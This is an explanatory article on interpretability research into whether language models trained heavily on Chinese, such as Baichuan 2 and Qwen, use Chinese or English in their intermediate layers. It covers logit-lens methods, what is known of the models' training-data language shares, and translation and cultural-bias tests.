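# Do language models trained mainly on Chinese work in Chinese internally?

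## What a latent language is and how it is read from a model

Large language models such as Meta's Llama usually learn from more English than any other language, yet many of them can read and write dozens of languages. Since 2024, researchers studying how they do this have found English words in the intermediate layers of several models, even when neither the prompt nor the answer contained any English. A model's latent language is the language whose tokens are most probable when researchers decode these layers. Researchers infer a latent language rather than observe it directly, as Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) stress in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*.

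Chinese companies and institutes have trained model families such as Baichuan, Qwen and ChatGLM from scratch on large amounts of Chinese text. If English turns up inside Llama because Llama learned mostly from English, Chinese should turn up inside a model that learned mostly from Chinese. The language a model uses internally matters for understanding how it works, and possibly for cultural bias, because a model that answers a Chinese question by way of English may bring English-speaking assumptions into the answer.

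### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama-2, the model family in the first experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At each step, the model predicts the next token.

To do this it replaces each token of the prompt with a vector, which is a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest). It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. The vector at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. Each layer adds something to the hidden state it receives:

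h_new = h_old + f(h_old and the hidden states of the earlier tokens)

Here f stands for that layer's computation. The hidden state has the same number of entries at every layer.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix, written W_U. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the multiplication gives each token a score. The closer a token's row and the hidden state are to pointing in the same direction, the higher the token's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

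### The logit lens

Because hidden states have the same shape throughout, one can apply the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer and see what comes out. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-2 and found that the middle layers often gave a sensible guess at the next word already. The technique is the logit lens ("logit" is the technical name for a token's score):

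P(next token | h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm(h) is the hidden state after the same rescaling the model applies just before its real output. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) describe the formula in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* as setting the contributions of all remaining layers to zero. It gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped those layers.

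The lens would produce nonsense if a model rotated its vectors at every layer, even though the model could still perform the same computation overall. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 mostly avoids this. Layers that add to a vector make it easy to keep the same coordinates from one layer to the next, and a standard training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, and the lens does fail on some models, which is why Belrose and colleagues built a "tuned lens" with a trained correction for each layer. Even where the plain lens works, it shows only the part of a hidden state that the unembedding matrix can turn into tokens.

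### The Llama-2 experiment

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), the founding study, came from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. It tested a claim already common in the press, that chatbots "think" in English and translate at the last moment, on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta had published the language mix of the training data, which developers seldom do. English made up 89.70% and Chinese 0.13%, so the models had seen about 690 times as much English as Chinese. Part of the remainder is programming code, according to *MEXA* (2024), a paper on multilingual evaluation. The Chinese share still came to 2.6 billion tokens, enough for Llama-2 to handle simple Chinese.

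The logit lens returns tokens, and some tokens belong to more than one language. For example, "an" is common in English, French and German. The researchers therefore wrote prompts with one obvious next word and chose words that they could assign to a single language. Chinese worked well because many Chinese words are a single token. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translation was also a single token, and found 139, mostly nouns.

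They used three kinds of prompt:

- Translation. Four lines each pair a foreign word with its Chinese translation, such as French "neige" with 雪 (snow). The fifth line gives French "fleur" and leaves the Chinese side open. The right answer is 花, flower.
- Repetition. The layout is the same, but both sides are Chinese, and the model only has to copy the last word.
- Cloze, or fill-in-the-blank. A sentence describes something that people give as a present and find in gardens, with the word itself missing. Two solved examples come first.

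The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer, at the last token of each prompt, and recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent. For "fleur", these are the probabilities of 花 and "flower". They also counted tokens that only begin the right word, such as "fl" or "flow", towards that word's probability. Both probabilities can be close to zero if the lens assigns most of the probability to other tokens.

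On translation and cloze prompts, the curves had the same shape in all three model sizes. Through the first half of the layers, the lens spread probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, so neither word had a noticeable share. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle layers, then declined while the Chinese word's probability slowly grew, overtook it, and rose steeply in the last five layers. In the "fleur" example, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly ended on 花, but its intermediate layers decoded to "flower", even though the prompt contained no English.

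The exception was repeating Chinese words, where the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one. When the model had to copy German, French or Russian words, English still came first. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model's vocabulary explains the difference. Every Chinese word in the test had its own token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The detour through English seems less pronounced when a word has its own token, which may matter for models whose vocabularies were designed for Chinese.

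Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, showed the same main pattern in the original study. So did Llama-2 when translating into Estonian, although only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token. Bayazit and colleagues ran similar prompts on the smallest Llama-2 in 2026 and again found a strong English signal when English was neither the source nor the target language. All of these tests used one-word tasks, which the original authors call toy-like, so they provide little evidence about longer text.

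### English, or concepts close to English?

The curves can be interpreted in two ways. One is that Llama-2 translates the prompt into English, solves the task in English and translates the answer back. The other is that it works in concepts, which are vectors that represent a meaning regardless of language, and that these vectors lie closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones. The logit lens alone cannot distinguish between the two, because it can only output tokens. A concept of "flower" that lies closest to the English word will decode as "flower".

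Wendler and colleagues preferred the second reading for a geometric reason. They measured how closely a hidden state lines up with the token vectors, which are the rows of the unembedding matrix, by averaging the squared cosine between the hidden state and every token vector. They divided this by the same average for the token vectors among themselves and called the square root of the result token energy. A value of 100% would mean that the hidden state lies as close to the token vectors as a typical token does. For the largest Llama-2, translating into Chinese, they found three phases.

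| Layers | Spread of the lens's predictions | Token energy | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Almost even over the vocabulary | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | Concentrated on a few tokens | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Concentrated on a few tokens | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

The main evidence is the token energy in the middle row. It should be high if the hidden state at layer 60 were simply the vector for the English word "flower". It stays low, so most of the hidden state points in directions that don't affect the next token. The researchers suggest that the model uses these directions to store context, the instruction to answer in Chinese, and features of the concept itself. In the last phase, the model discards information that is no longer needed and selects a word. On this reading, English is still a kind of pivot, but more in meaning than in vocabulary.

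In the ETH Board's *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?*, Robert West, who heads the laboratory, said the concepts lean towards English because around 90% of the models' training data was in English.

Low token energy is good evidence against the crudest version of the first reading, in which the middle layers hold an English word and little else. It is weaker evidence for the second, because it shows that the hidden state contains a lot besides "flower" but not what that is. *Do Llamas Work in English?* acknowledges that little is known about the structure of its "concept space". Later work has found evidence for both readings. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) altered hidden states instead of only decoding them. They found that the model could still use a concept averaged over several languages, and translated slightly better with it than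 with a concept from one language, which favours shared concepts.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue instead that models make their key word choices in an English-centred space. They had four models write whole sentences in other languages and found that nouns and verbs often appeared first in English, while in two of the models grammatical words such as articles and prepositions mostly did not. Both sides accept that the middle layers lean towards English, but they disagree over whether the underlying concepts are shared across languages or are themselves English in character.

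### What this predicts for Chinese models

Both readings lead to the same prediction for a Chinese-dominant model, meaning one trained from scratch with Chinese as the largest language in the data. Such a model should show Chinese where Llama-2 shows English. If a model translates into the language it handles best, that should be the most common language in its training data. If it works in concepts, they should lie nearest to the tokens that were most common in that data. Testing the prediction therefore tests the assumption the two readings share, that the dominant training language sets the latent language, but it can't settle whether models work in concepts.

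Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, turn the assumption into an inequality that can fail. Take a text that is not in the model's dominant language, and compare two versions of the next word at a middle layer:

P(word in the dominant language | h) > P(same word in the language of the text | h)

Wu and colleagues give the example of a Chinese sentence whose opening means "This paper is so hard to". When an English-dominant model processes it, "write" should be more probable in the middle layers than 写, the Chinese for "write". When a Chinese-dominant model processes the English sentence, 写 should be more probable than "write" in those layers. They reported this kind of reversal in Baichuan 2.

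There was some reason to expect models trained mainly on Chinese to work in Chinese internally. The idea that the dominant language becomes the default comes from 2024 work, according to *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026), which also cites a finding that Chinese was the main internal language of Chinese Llama, a Llama model with further training on Chinese. Evidence from models trained on more mixed data is consistent with this. Bayazit and colleagues found a weaker internal role for English in Aya-23, which Cohere built for 23 languages, and a still weaker one in the Swiss model Apertus. Schut and colleagues found that 71% of the Mandarin words produced by Google's Gemma-2-27B passed through English, against 41% for a larger version of Aya-23, though they note that model size may explain part of the difference. These comparisons suggest that models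 rely less on English as its share of the training data shrinks, but they don't show that another language takes its place.

In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested LLM-jp, a model trained from scratch on equal parts Japanese and English. On Japanese repetition and cloze prompts, English was almost absent from the middle layers. In those layers, Japanese was more probable than English when the answer had to be in Chinese, but less probable when it had to be in French. LLM-jp thus seems to have two latent languages, and which one is more probable depends on the language of the answer.

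Finding Chinese in the middle layers during a Chinese task is weak evidence that a model works in Chinese internally, because it may only reflect the language of the prompt or the answer. Even Llama-2 showed Chinese early when it had to repeat Chinese words. A better test keeps Chinese out of the task, for example by asking for the German translation of the French word "fleur". A Chinese-dominant model should pass through 花 before reaching "Blume" if it works in Chinese internally, just as Llama-2 should pass through "flower".

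The clearest evidence against the prediction would be English in the middle layers of a Chinese-dominant model during a task that contains no English, especially one entirely in Chinese. A latent language that changed with the task would also count against the prediction, as would meaningful lens output in which no language predominated. Meaningless lens output would not be evidence for or against it.

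English made up most of Llama-2's training data, so a model trained on only slightly more Chinese than English is a much weaker test of whether the main training language becomes the latent one. Finding English in that model's middle layers would refute the strict rule that the largest language always becomes the latent language, but would leave open the possibility that a language needs a large lead to do so. Interpreting any of the results therefore requires knowing how much Chinese and how much English each model was trained on.

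## How much Chinese these models were trained on

The developers of Baichuan 2 and Qwen give only a total number of tokens and a general description of the languages, whereas Meta published a breakdown by language for Llama-2. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say whether Chinese was the largest language in the Baichuan 2 or Qwen data. The disclosed figures follow, with Llama-2 for comparison.

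| Model | Year | Training tokens | Vocabulary | Chinese share | English share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 2023 | 2 trillion | 32,000 | 0.13% | 89.70% |
| GLM-130B | 2022 | 400 billion | – | About 50% | About 50% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 2023 | About 1 trillion | – | Reportedly half | Reportedly half |
| Baichuan 2 | 2023 | 2.6 trillion | 125,696 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Qwen | 2023 | 2.2 to 3 trillion | About 152,000 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
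| Chinese Tiny LLM | 2024 | 1.25 trillion | 125,696 | 67% | 25% |
| GLM-4 | 2024 | About 10 trillion | 150,000 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Qwen2 | 2024 | 7 trillion | About 152,000 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 18 trillion | 151,643 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | 151,669 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Qwen3.8 | 2026 | Undisclosed | 248,077 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

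### What the developers have disclosed

*Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) lists webpages, books, research papers and code among its data sources and charts the data by category, but doesn't break it down by language. It describes its two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, as multilingual and contrasts them with open models that focus on English. That is a reason to expect plenty of Chinese in the data, though not necessarily more Chinese than English.

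The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba gives no percentage for Chinese or English in the training data of any version from the first Qwen to Qwen3. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) says that "a significant portion" of the first models' data is in those two languages. The total rose from 3 trillion tokens for Qwen1.5 to 7 trillion for Qwen2, partly because the team added code, mathematics and text in other languages (*Qwen2 Technical Report*, 2024). For Qwen2.5, the team cut back on shopping, social media and entertainment pages and increased the proportion of technology, science and academic research (Qwen Team, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). Qwen3 was trained on twice as many tokens as Qwen2.5, and the number of languages rose from 29 to 119, counting dialects (Qwen Team, *Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong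 and colleagues, 2026) notes that the team has published neither a token total nor a technical report for Qwen3.8.

The ChatGLM family comes from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGLM-6B, the first small model, was trained on about one trillion tokens of Chinese and English. GLM-4 was trained on about ten trillion, mostly in the same two languages, with a small amount of text from 24 others. The paper doesn't give the proportions of Chinese and English, but *Chinese Tiny LLM* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports an equal split for ChatGLM. *Can LLMs Assist Computer Education?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, from another Chinese company, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens across all languages.

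Vocabulary sizes are easier to find, and they matter because the logit lens can only return tokens in the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues compared how compactly several vocabularies encode text, with lower scores meaning fewer tokens. Llama-2 scored 1.037, ChatGLM2 (64,794 tokens) 0.527 and Baichuan 2 0.498, so Baichuan 2 uses about half as many tokens as Llama-2 for the same text. Yang and colleagues also allowed tokens long enough to hold a whole Chinese phrase. In Qwen3.8, almost every common Chinese character has a token, and only 0.44% of the tokens in a sample of Chinese web text were fragments of characters.

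A model's vocabulary can handle Chinese well even if most of its training data wasn't Chinese. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the research project BigScience, has a vocabulary of 250,680 tokens and scored 0.501, almost the same as Baichuan 2. Yet its training data contain more English than Chinese, according to *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese* (2023). The developers of Qwen and GLM-4 both added Chinese tokens to a vocabulary that OpenAI uses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

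### The disputed label "Chinese-dominant"

Researchers have had to label these models without knowing how much of the training data was in each language. Wu and colleagues, who reported finding Chinese in the middle layers of Baichuan 2, call the model Chinese-dominant and cite its developers' paper, but that paper gives no breakdown by language.

In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) use the same model as an example of a more balanced mix of English and Chinese. They studied cultural bias in systems that answer questions about images. To isolate the effect of the training language, they built one set of systems on Llama-2 and another on Baichuan 2. They give 2 trillion training tokens for both models, but Baichuan 2's developers report 2.6 trillion, so the comparison was less closely matched than it appeared.

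*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts Baichuan 2 in a class of models trained on a "roughly equal amount of tokens" from two or more languages. However, its list of models leaves Baichuan 2's percentages blank and notes that the proportions are undisclosed. The class is also loose, since it includes both the Japanese model LLM-jp-3, with 45.8% English and 48.6% Japanese, and the Arabic model Jais, with 59.0% English and 29.4% Arabic.

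Du and colleagues reviewed the field in April 2024, including Baichuan, Qwen and ChatGLM, and called it uncertain whether any existing model had Chinese as its primary language.

The claims about Qwen are weaker. *Getting More from Less* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested Qwen1.5 and says only that it is not English-centric. The paper infers this from the developers' remark that the training data contains a significant portion of English and Chinese. The inference is shaky, because a mix of 60% English and 20% Chinese would also fit that remark.

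Some of the disagreement is about the word "dominant", which can mean either the largest language in the data or one that is far ahead of the others. English is the largest language in BLOOM's data and Chinese the second largest. Wu and colleagues treat BLOOM as having no dominant language because its mix is relatively balanced, while Du and colleagues write that English remains dominant in it. For Baichuan 2, the published figures are not enough to establish that Chinese was even the largest language.

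### Models with known proportions

GLM-130B, which the Tsinghua and Zhipu group trained before ChatGLM, is the clearest case of a balanced bilingual model. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports roughly 200 billion training tokens in each language. However, the model would be awkward to compare with Llama-2 because it learned mainly by filling in missing stretches of text, and in some of that training it could use the words on both sides of the gap.

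Chinese Tiny LLM was trained mostly on Chinese. Du and colleagues trained this 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 840.48 billion Chinese tokens, about 2.7 times the 314.88 billion English tokens, plus 99.3 billion tokens of code. They call it the first Chinese-centric large language model, although the older CPM and PanGu-α were also built for Chinese.

Chinese Tiny LLM would be a good model for testing whether the largest training language becomes the one a model uses internally. Its developers released the data and training procedure, and it shares Baichuan 2's vocabulary, so vocabulary could not explain differences between the two. Wu, Zhong, Zhang and their colleagues all decoded intermediate layers, but the only models trained from scratch in China that they tested were Baichuan 2 and Qwen1.5. None of them tested Chinese Tiny LLM, CPM or PanGu-α.

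The small Chinese-Pythia models, described in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), were trained even more exclusively on Chinese. They have between 14 million and 1.4 billion parameters and learned from 30 billion tokens of Chinese web text. They were built to study how people read Chinese, and each has 40 snapshots saved during training. Finding Chinese in their middle layers would be unsurprising, because the data contains so little English. The models could still serve as a control, showing what the logit lens returns when a model has learned hardly any English.

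It also matters whether a model was trained from scratch. *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese* reports that the developers of MOSS, another Chinese model, used 100 billion tokens of Chinese text and only 20 billion of English. But they started from CodeGen, an existing model, and any tendency CodeGen had to pass through English may have survived the later training.

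A model's country of origin is a poor guide to the languages in its training data. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) work at Zhipu and Tsinghua, where ChatGLM was developed. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained more than 30 research models on four times as much English as Chinese. They don't say that the released ChatGLM models had the same mix.

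### Estimating the shares from outside

Similar scores in English and Chinese don't show that a model was trained on similar amounts of each, so they can't be used to infer the missing shares. Chinese Tiny LLM was trained on far more Chinese than English, yet it scored 37.11 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in English, and 36.4 on CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart. Baichuan 2's larger version scored 59.17 on MMLU and 61.97 on CMMLU, which is also compatible with a large Chinese majority in its training data.

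A model's parameters also provide some evidence of how often each token appeared in training. The matrix that converts input tokens into vectors has a row for each token, and training tends to move the rows of frequent tokens further from their starting values. In their study of Qwen3.8, Zhang and colleagues used the lengths of these rows to estimate how often certain rare tokens, each standing for a single byte of a character, appeared in training. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the result was within a factor of four of an estimate from public text. This method is too imprecise to estimate how much of the training data was Chinese, since 25% and 40% differ by a factor of only 1.6.

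The researchers also had to assume a starting language mix for the estimate from public text. They tried six mixes, with Chinese at 15% to 40% and English at 30% to 60%. Chinese exceeded English in only one. These figures are guesses, but they show how wide a range specialists consider plausible for a leading Chinese model.

### Why code and mathematics blur the count

Even a published percentage for English can be hard to interpret, because much of the training data is code. Programming languages use English keywords such as "return" and "while", and programmers often write names and comments in English whatever their first language. Mathematical text can also mix formulas with English words. Counting all of this as English overstates how much ordinary English a model was trained on, but excluding it leaves out a large number of English words.

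Developers differ in whether they count code as English. Du and colleagues count it separately in Chinese Tiny LLM. For the research models trained on four parts English to one part Chinese, the researchers included code in the English corpus. Code made up 10% of that corpus, so the 80% labeled "English" was about 72% English text and 8% code.

Counting code as English hardly matters for Chinese Tiny LLM, because it would raise the English share from 25% to 33%, still only half the Chinese share. It matters much more when the shares of the two languages are close. The most Chinese of the six mixes assumed for Qwen3.8 has 40% Chinese, 30% English, 12% code and 5% mathematics. Counting its code and mathematics as English would raise English to 47%, making it the largest language.

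Code can make up most of a model's training data. DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, of which 87% were code and 13% were English and Chinese text combined, according to *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024). General models are also trained on a lot of code. For Qwen2.5, the Qwen team used data it had collected for its specialised coding and mathematics models. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) gives the sizes of these two collections as over 5.5 trillion and over 1 trillion tokens. The team doesn't say how much of this data it used, but all of it would make up about 36% of Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens.

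The Qwen team used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code for training Qwen3, but doesn't say which languages this text is in. It also trained Qwen3 on about 5 trillion tokens in a separate stage with a higher proportion of science, code and reasoning.

Code may affect the latent language directly. Wu and colleagues found that hidden states often decode to English words when a model processes code. Training on code could therefore lead a model to form representations close to English words, even if its ordinary training text contains more Chinese than English. This could explain the English in the middle layers of a Chinese-built model, but testing it would require models that differ only in how much code they were trained on.

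### What the tests can show without the shares

Many of the tests on Chinese-built models use bilingual models whose proportions of Chinese and English training data are unknown. Finding Chinese in the middle layers of Baichuan 2 would support the rule that the largest training language becomes the latent one, but only if Chinese was the largest, and finding English there would not refute the rule, because English might have been the largest. Researchers can't use the lens result to work out which language was larger, since that would assume the rule they are testing.

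The results can still help test a weaker claim, that a model with enough Chinese in its training data need not pass through English. Baichuan 2's training data is mainly English and Chinese, so the proportion of Chinese must be far higher than in Llama-2's. If Baichuan 2 passes through Chinese on a task that contains no Chinese, then English is not the only possible latent language, regardless of which of the two made up more of the data.

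Even in Chinese Tiny LLM's training data, Chinese leads other languages by far less than English does in Llama-2's. Finding English in Chinese Tiny LLM's middle layers would therefore not show whether a model trained with a larger Chinese lead would also use English there.

Results for one version of Qwen may not hold for the next. Between Qwen1.5 and Qwen3, the training data grew twelvefold, and the developers added many languages along with more code, mathematics and machine-written text. The Chinese share could have risen or fallen. If the two versions have different latent languages, the cause could be the share of Chinese, the amount of code or another change.

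## Tests with one-word answers: cloze, translation and questions about culture

The most direct way to test a Chinese-built model is to repeat the Llama-2 experiment on it, as Zhong and colleagues did with Baichuan 2 in 2025. When the whole task was in Chinese, the middle layers decoded to Chinese, with very little English. In translation, both Chinese and English could appear, depending on the languages of the task. The only comparable result for another Chinese-built model is for Qwen1.5, reported in a single sentence of a paper on a different topic.

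### The models and the word list

Zhong and colleagues chose two models each for Chinese, Japanese, French and Arabic. In each pair, one was a model they classified as balanced bilingual, and the other was an existing model, such as Llama-2, with further training in that language.

Their balanced model for Chinese was the 13-billion-parameter version of Baichuan 2, although its proportions of Chinese and English are undisclosed. The other Chinese model was ChineseLLaMA2, a Llama-2 model of the same size trained further on only Chinese text. It serves only as a contrast because it started from Llama-2, which was the English-dominant comparison.

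Wendler and colleagues had used only Chinese words that were single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary. The Kyoto team also wanted to include Japanese, but some words are written the same way in Japanese and Chinese, and the lens can't show which language such a word belongs to. They therefore started from a database that compares Japanese and Chinese vocabulary, and kept words with the same meaning but different written forms. They had GPT-4 translate the Japanese words into English and French, and corrected its mistakes. This gave them 166 words in four languages.

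The Chinese and Japanese written forms of a word often differ by only one character. "Music" is 音乐 in Chinese and 音楽 in Japanese, and "principle" is 原则 in Chinese and 原則 in Japanese. The Japanese form of "principle" is also the traditional Chinese one, so the written form doesn't always distinguish the two languages.

### Scoring a word made of several tokens

In the Llama-2 experiment, any token that began the right word counted towards it. That rule breaks down for "principle", because 原 begins both the Chinese and the Japanese word. In their 2024 preprint, Zhong and colleagues give two further reasons for scoring whole words: many words need several tokens, and a single Chinese or Japanese character often has no clear meaning on its own. Their score for a word with n tokens at a given layer is

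P(word) = p1 × p2 × … × pn

To get p1, they apply the lens to the last position of the prompt and read the probability of the word's first token. They then add that token to the prompt, even if another token had a higher probability, and read the probability of the second token at the same layer. They repeat this until the word is complete.

Suppose a model has to translate the French "principe" into Japanese, and its vocabulary splits both the Chinese 原则 and the Japanese 原則 into single characters. The following numbers are invented. At layer 30, the lens gives 原 a probability of 0.5, which counts towards both words. With 原 added to the prompt, the lens at the same layer gives 则 a probability of 0.6 and 則 0.2.

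- Chinese 原则: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- Japanese 原則: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

The Chinese word is three times as probable as the Japanese one at this layer, although the first token alone couldn't distinguish them. For a word such as "preparation" (准备 in Chinese, 準備 in Japanese), the first characters differ, so p1 contains most of the information about the language.

The score is biased toward words with fewer tokens, because multiplying probabilities can only make them smaller. If each token has a probability of 0.7, a one-token word scores 0.7 and a three-token word scores 0.34. Baichuan 2's developers designed its vocabulary to encode Chinese compactly, so a Chinese word may well have fewer tokens than its Japanese counterpart and score higher for that reason alone. The bias should matter less between Chinese and English, since common English words are usually one token too.

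### Chinese cloze questions

GPT-4 wrote the descriptions for the cloze task. For example, it described "music" as an art made of sounds people can hear. Each prompt was entirely in the language being tested.

Llama-2 again passed through English, whatever the language of the prompt. The balanced models, including Baichuan 2, relied mainly on their specialised language from the early layers onwards and used English only minimally. Only the French model Lucie differed, sometimes giving the English word a higher probability. The researchers attributed this to words that English and French share, a problem that doesn't arise with Chinese.

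This is good evidence that a model can answer a Chinese question without passing through English. The task doesn't prevent English from appearing, since Llama-2 produced it under the same conditions. Copying is also an unlikely explanation, because the model has to find the answer from a description that doesn't contain it. In one-word tests of Llama-2, Aya-23 and Apertus, Bayazit and colleagues found that copying gave high, sharp probabilities for the expected language, while the cloze task gave lower peaks and more competing languages.

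This result is weaker evidence that Baichuan 2 works in Chinese in general, because both the question and the answer were in Chinese. A model that worked in whatever language the user wrote in would produce the same curves.

In the models with further training, the specialised language appeared in the early layers, but English predominated in most of these models. Zhong and colleagues don't list the exceptions, and ChineseLLaMA2 could be one, given the earlier finding that Chinese was the main internal language of Chinese Llama. Across the group, the result suggests that a model's first training language leaves traces that later training doesn't remove. Two models that handle Chinese equally well could therefore differ in their middle layers because one was trained on English first.

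### Translation and the similarity of languages

The translation task can separate a model's bias toward one language from the effect of the prompt's language. Zhong and colleagues used English, French, Japanese and Chinese as both source and target, which gives 12 translation directions and four repetition tasks. At each layer, they recorded the probability of the answer in English, in the model's specialised language and in the target language.

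In one example, the model has to translate the French "préparation" into the Chinese 准备. Llama-2's middle layers decode to "prepar", the beginning of the English word. The middle layers of LLM-jp-3, the balanced Japanese model, decode to the Japanese 準備, although the prompt contains no Japanese.

The paper describes the full set of translation directions for the Japanese models and reports in an appendix that the Chinese models behave the same way. The specialised language becomes more probable in the earlier middle layers the more it resembles the source language, and in the later middle layers the more it resembles the target. In the balanced models, this can produce a sequence that the researchers call a probabilistic cascade. The latent language closer to the source rises in probability first, then gives way to the one closer to the target, which gives way to the target language itself.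 They report this cascade in Baichuan 2.

Baichuan 2 has two latent languages: English, which is closer to French, and Chinese, which is closer to Japanese. Under the general pattern, a translation from French to Japanese should therefore go through English and then Chinese before reaching Japanese. For "préparation", that means "preparation", then 准备, then 準備. From Japanese to French, the order should be Chinese, English, French. The appendix doesn't discuss these two directions separately, and the strength of each stage may vary.

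This result is stronger evidence for Chinese as a latent language than the cloze result, because the Chinese word is neither in the prompt nor the right answer. It supports the weaker claim that a model with enough Chinese in its training data doesn't have to rely on English alone. It also counts against the idea that Baichuan 2 has one fixed latent language. The table compares the results expected if the latent language is fixed with those expected if it depends on similarity.

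| Task | Prediction if Chinese is the fixed latent language | Prediction if similarity decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese cloze | Chinese | Chinese |
| French to Japanese | Chinese | English, then Chinese |
| Japanese to French | Chinese | Chinese, then English |
| French to German | Chinese | English |

The two ideas predict the same result on the cloze task. They predict different results in the second and third rows, where the cascade favours similarity. Zhong and colleagues didn't test the fourth row, which would be the clearest case. Only two of their 12 translation directions leave out both English and Chinese, and both involve Japanese. Nobody has shown Baichuan 2 passing through Chinese on a task where all the languages are unlike Chinese, and the similarity rule predicts that it wouldn't.

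"Similarity" is ambiguous here. Chinese and Japanese are unrelated by descent and have very different grammar, but they resemble each other mainly in their characters and in the many words Japanese has borrowed from Chinese. With only four languages, the tests can't show whether Baichuan 2 responds to shared vocabulary or just to the script. Testing Korean would help, because it has also borrowed many Chinese words, but Koreans normally write them in their own alphabet.

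Shared characters could also raise the Chinese score directly. To output 原則, a model must give 原 a high probability, and 原 also counts towards the Chinese word. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the 2024 preprint, Zhong and colleagues tested Llama-2 on French and Chinese tasks with the same kind of word list, and the probability of the Japanese word stayed close to zero. If overlapping characters were enough, Japanese should have appeared whenever Llama-2 had to write Chinese. Japanese did appear in the balanced Japanese model when the answer was in Chinese, so that model's training must have contributed. The preprint covers only Japanese models, and there is no equally direct check for Chinese words appearing internally before a Japanese answer.

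The similarity rule has at least one exception. Swallow, a version of Llama-2 with further training in Japanese, gave Japanese words more probability when translating from Chinese into French than from French into Chinese, the opposite of what the rule predicts. The researchers suggest that Swallow's training data may have contained pairs of French and Chinese words, but say this is hard to verify.

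Llama-2 doesn't follow the rule either, since it uses English internally even when its output is Chinese. Similarity may matter only when no language far outweighs the others in the training data. In that case, we could infer little from Baichuan 2 about a model trained on, say, nine parts Chinese to one part English, which might use Chinese internally for everything.

The preprint also examined how the latent language turns into the language of the answer. The researchers took 30 pairs of English and Japanese synonyms that were single tokens in Swallow's vocabulary. They subtracted the hidden state at layer 26, where English was usually the most probable language, from the hidden state at layer 40, the last layer. They averaged the differences and added the average to the layer-26 states, which then decoded to Japanese words instead of English ones. Most of the change was in a small number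 of the vector's 5,120 entries.

The researchers conclude that a few entries mark the language while the rest hold the meaning, which would fit the idea of shared concepts. But they do not mention testing the average on a separate set of words, and they only decoded the altered states with the lens. They also did not repeat the experiment on a Chinese model.

### Questions about "our country"

The preprint gives a Japanese example of the cultural bias that going through English might cause. When Llama-2 was asked in which month the school year starts in Japan, its middle layers favoured September, the usual month in the United States. The correct answer, April, overtook September only near the final layers. The balanced Japanese model didn't favour September first. This question can't test for the same bias with China, where school also starts in September.

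For the 2025 paper, Zhong and colleagues wrote 49 questions whose answers differ from country to country, such as the name of the highest mountain. They put each model through two steps:

- Reference answers. The model answers the question about the United States in English and about China in Chinese, with the country named each time. For the highest mountain, correct answers would be "McKinley" and 珠穆朗玛峰 (Everest).
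- The test. The researchers replace the name of the country with "our country", which is 我国 in Chinese, and ask again. They then follow the probability of both reference answers through the layers.

When the question was in Chinese, Llama-2's middle layers first favoured the American answer in English. The same happened in the other languages tested, and sometimes the model's final answer was still the American one. For example, when asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", it answered "English". Baichuan 2 and ChineseLLaMA2 did not tend to start with the American answer when the question was in Chinese.

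When asked in English about "our country", all three models in the Japanese comparison favoured the American answer, including the two specialised in Japanese. The paper reports similar trends for the other languages. These findings fit the translation results. If Baichuan 2 always worked in Chinese and took its cultural assumptions from Chinese, an English question about "our country" should first lead it to the answer for China.

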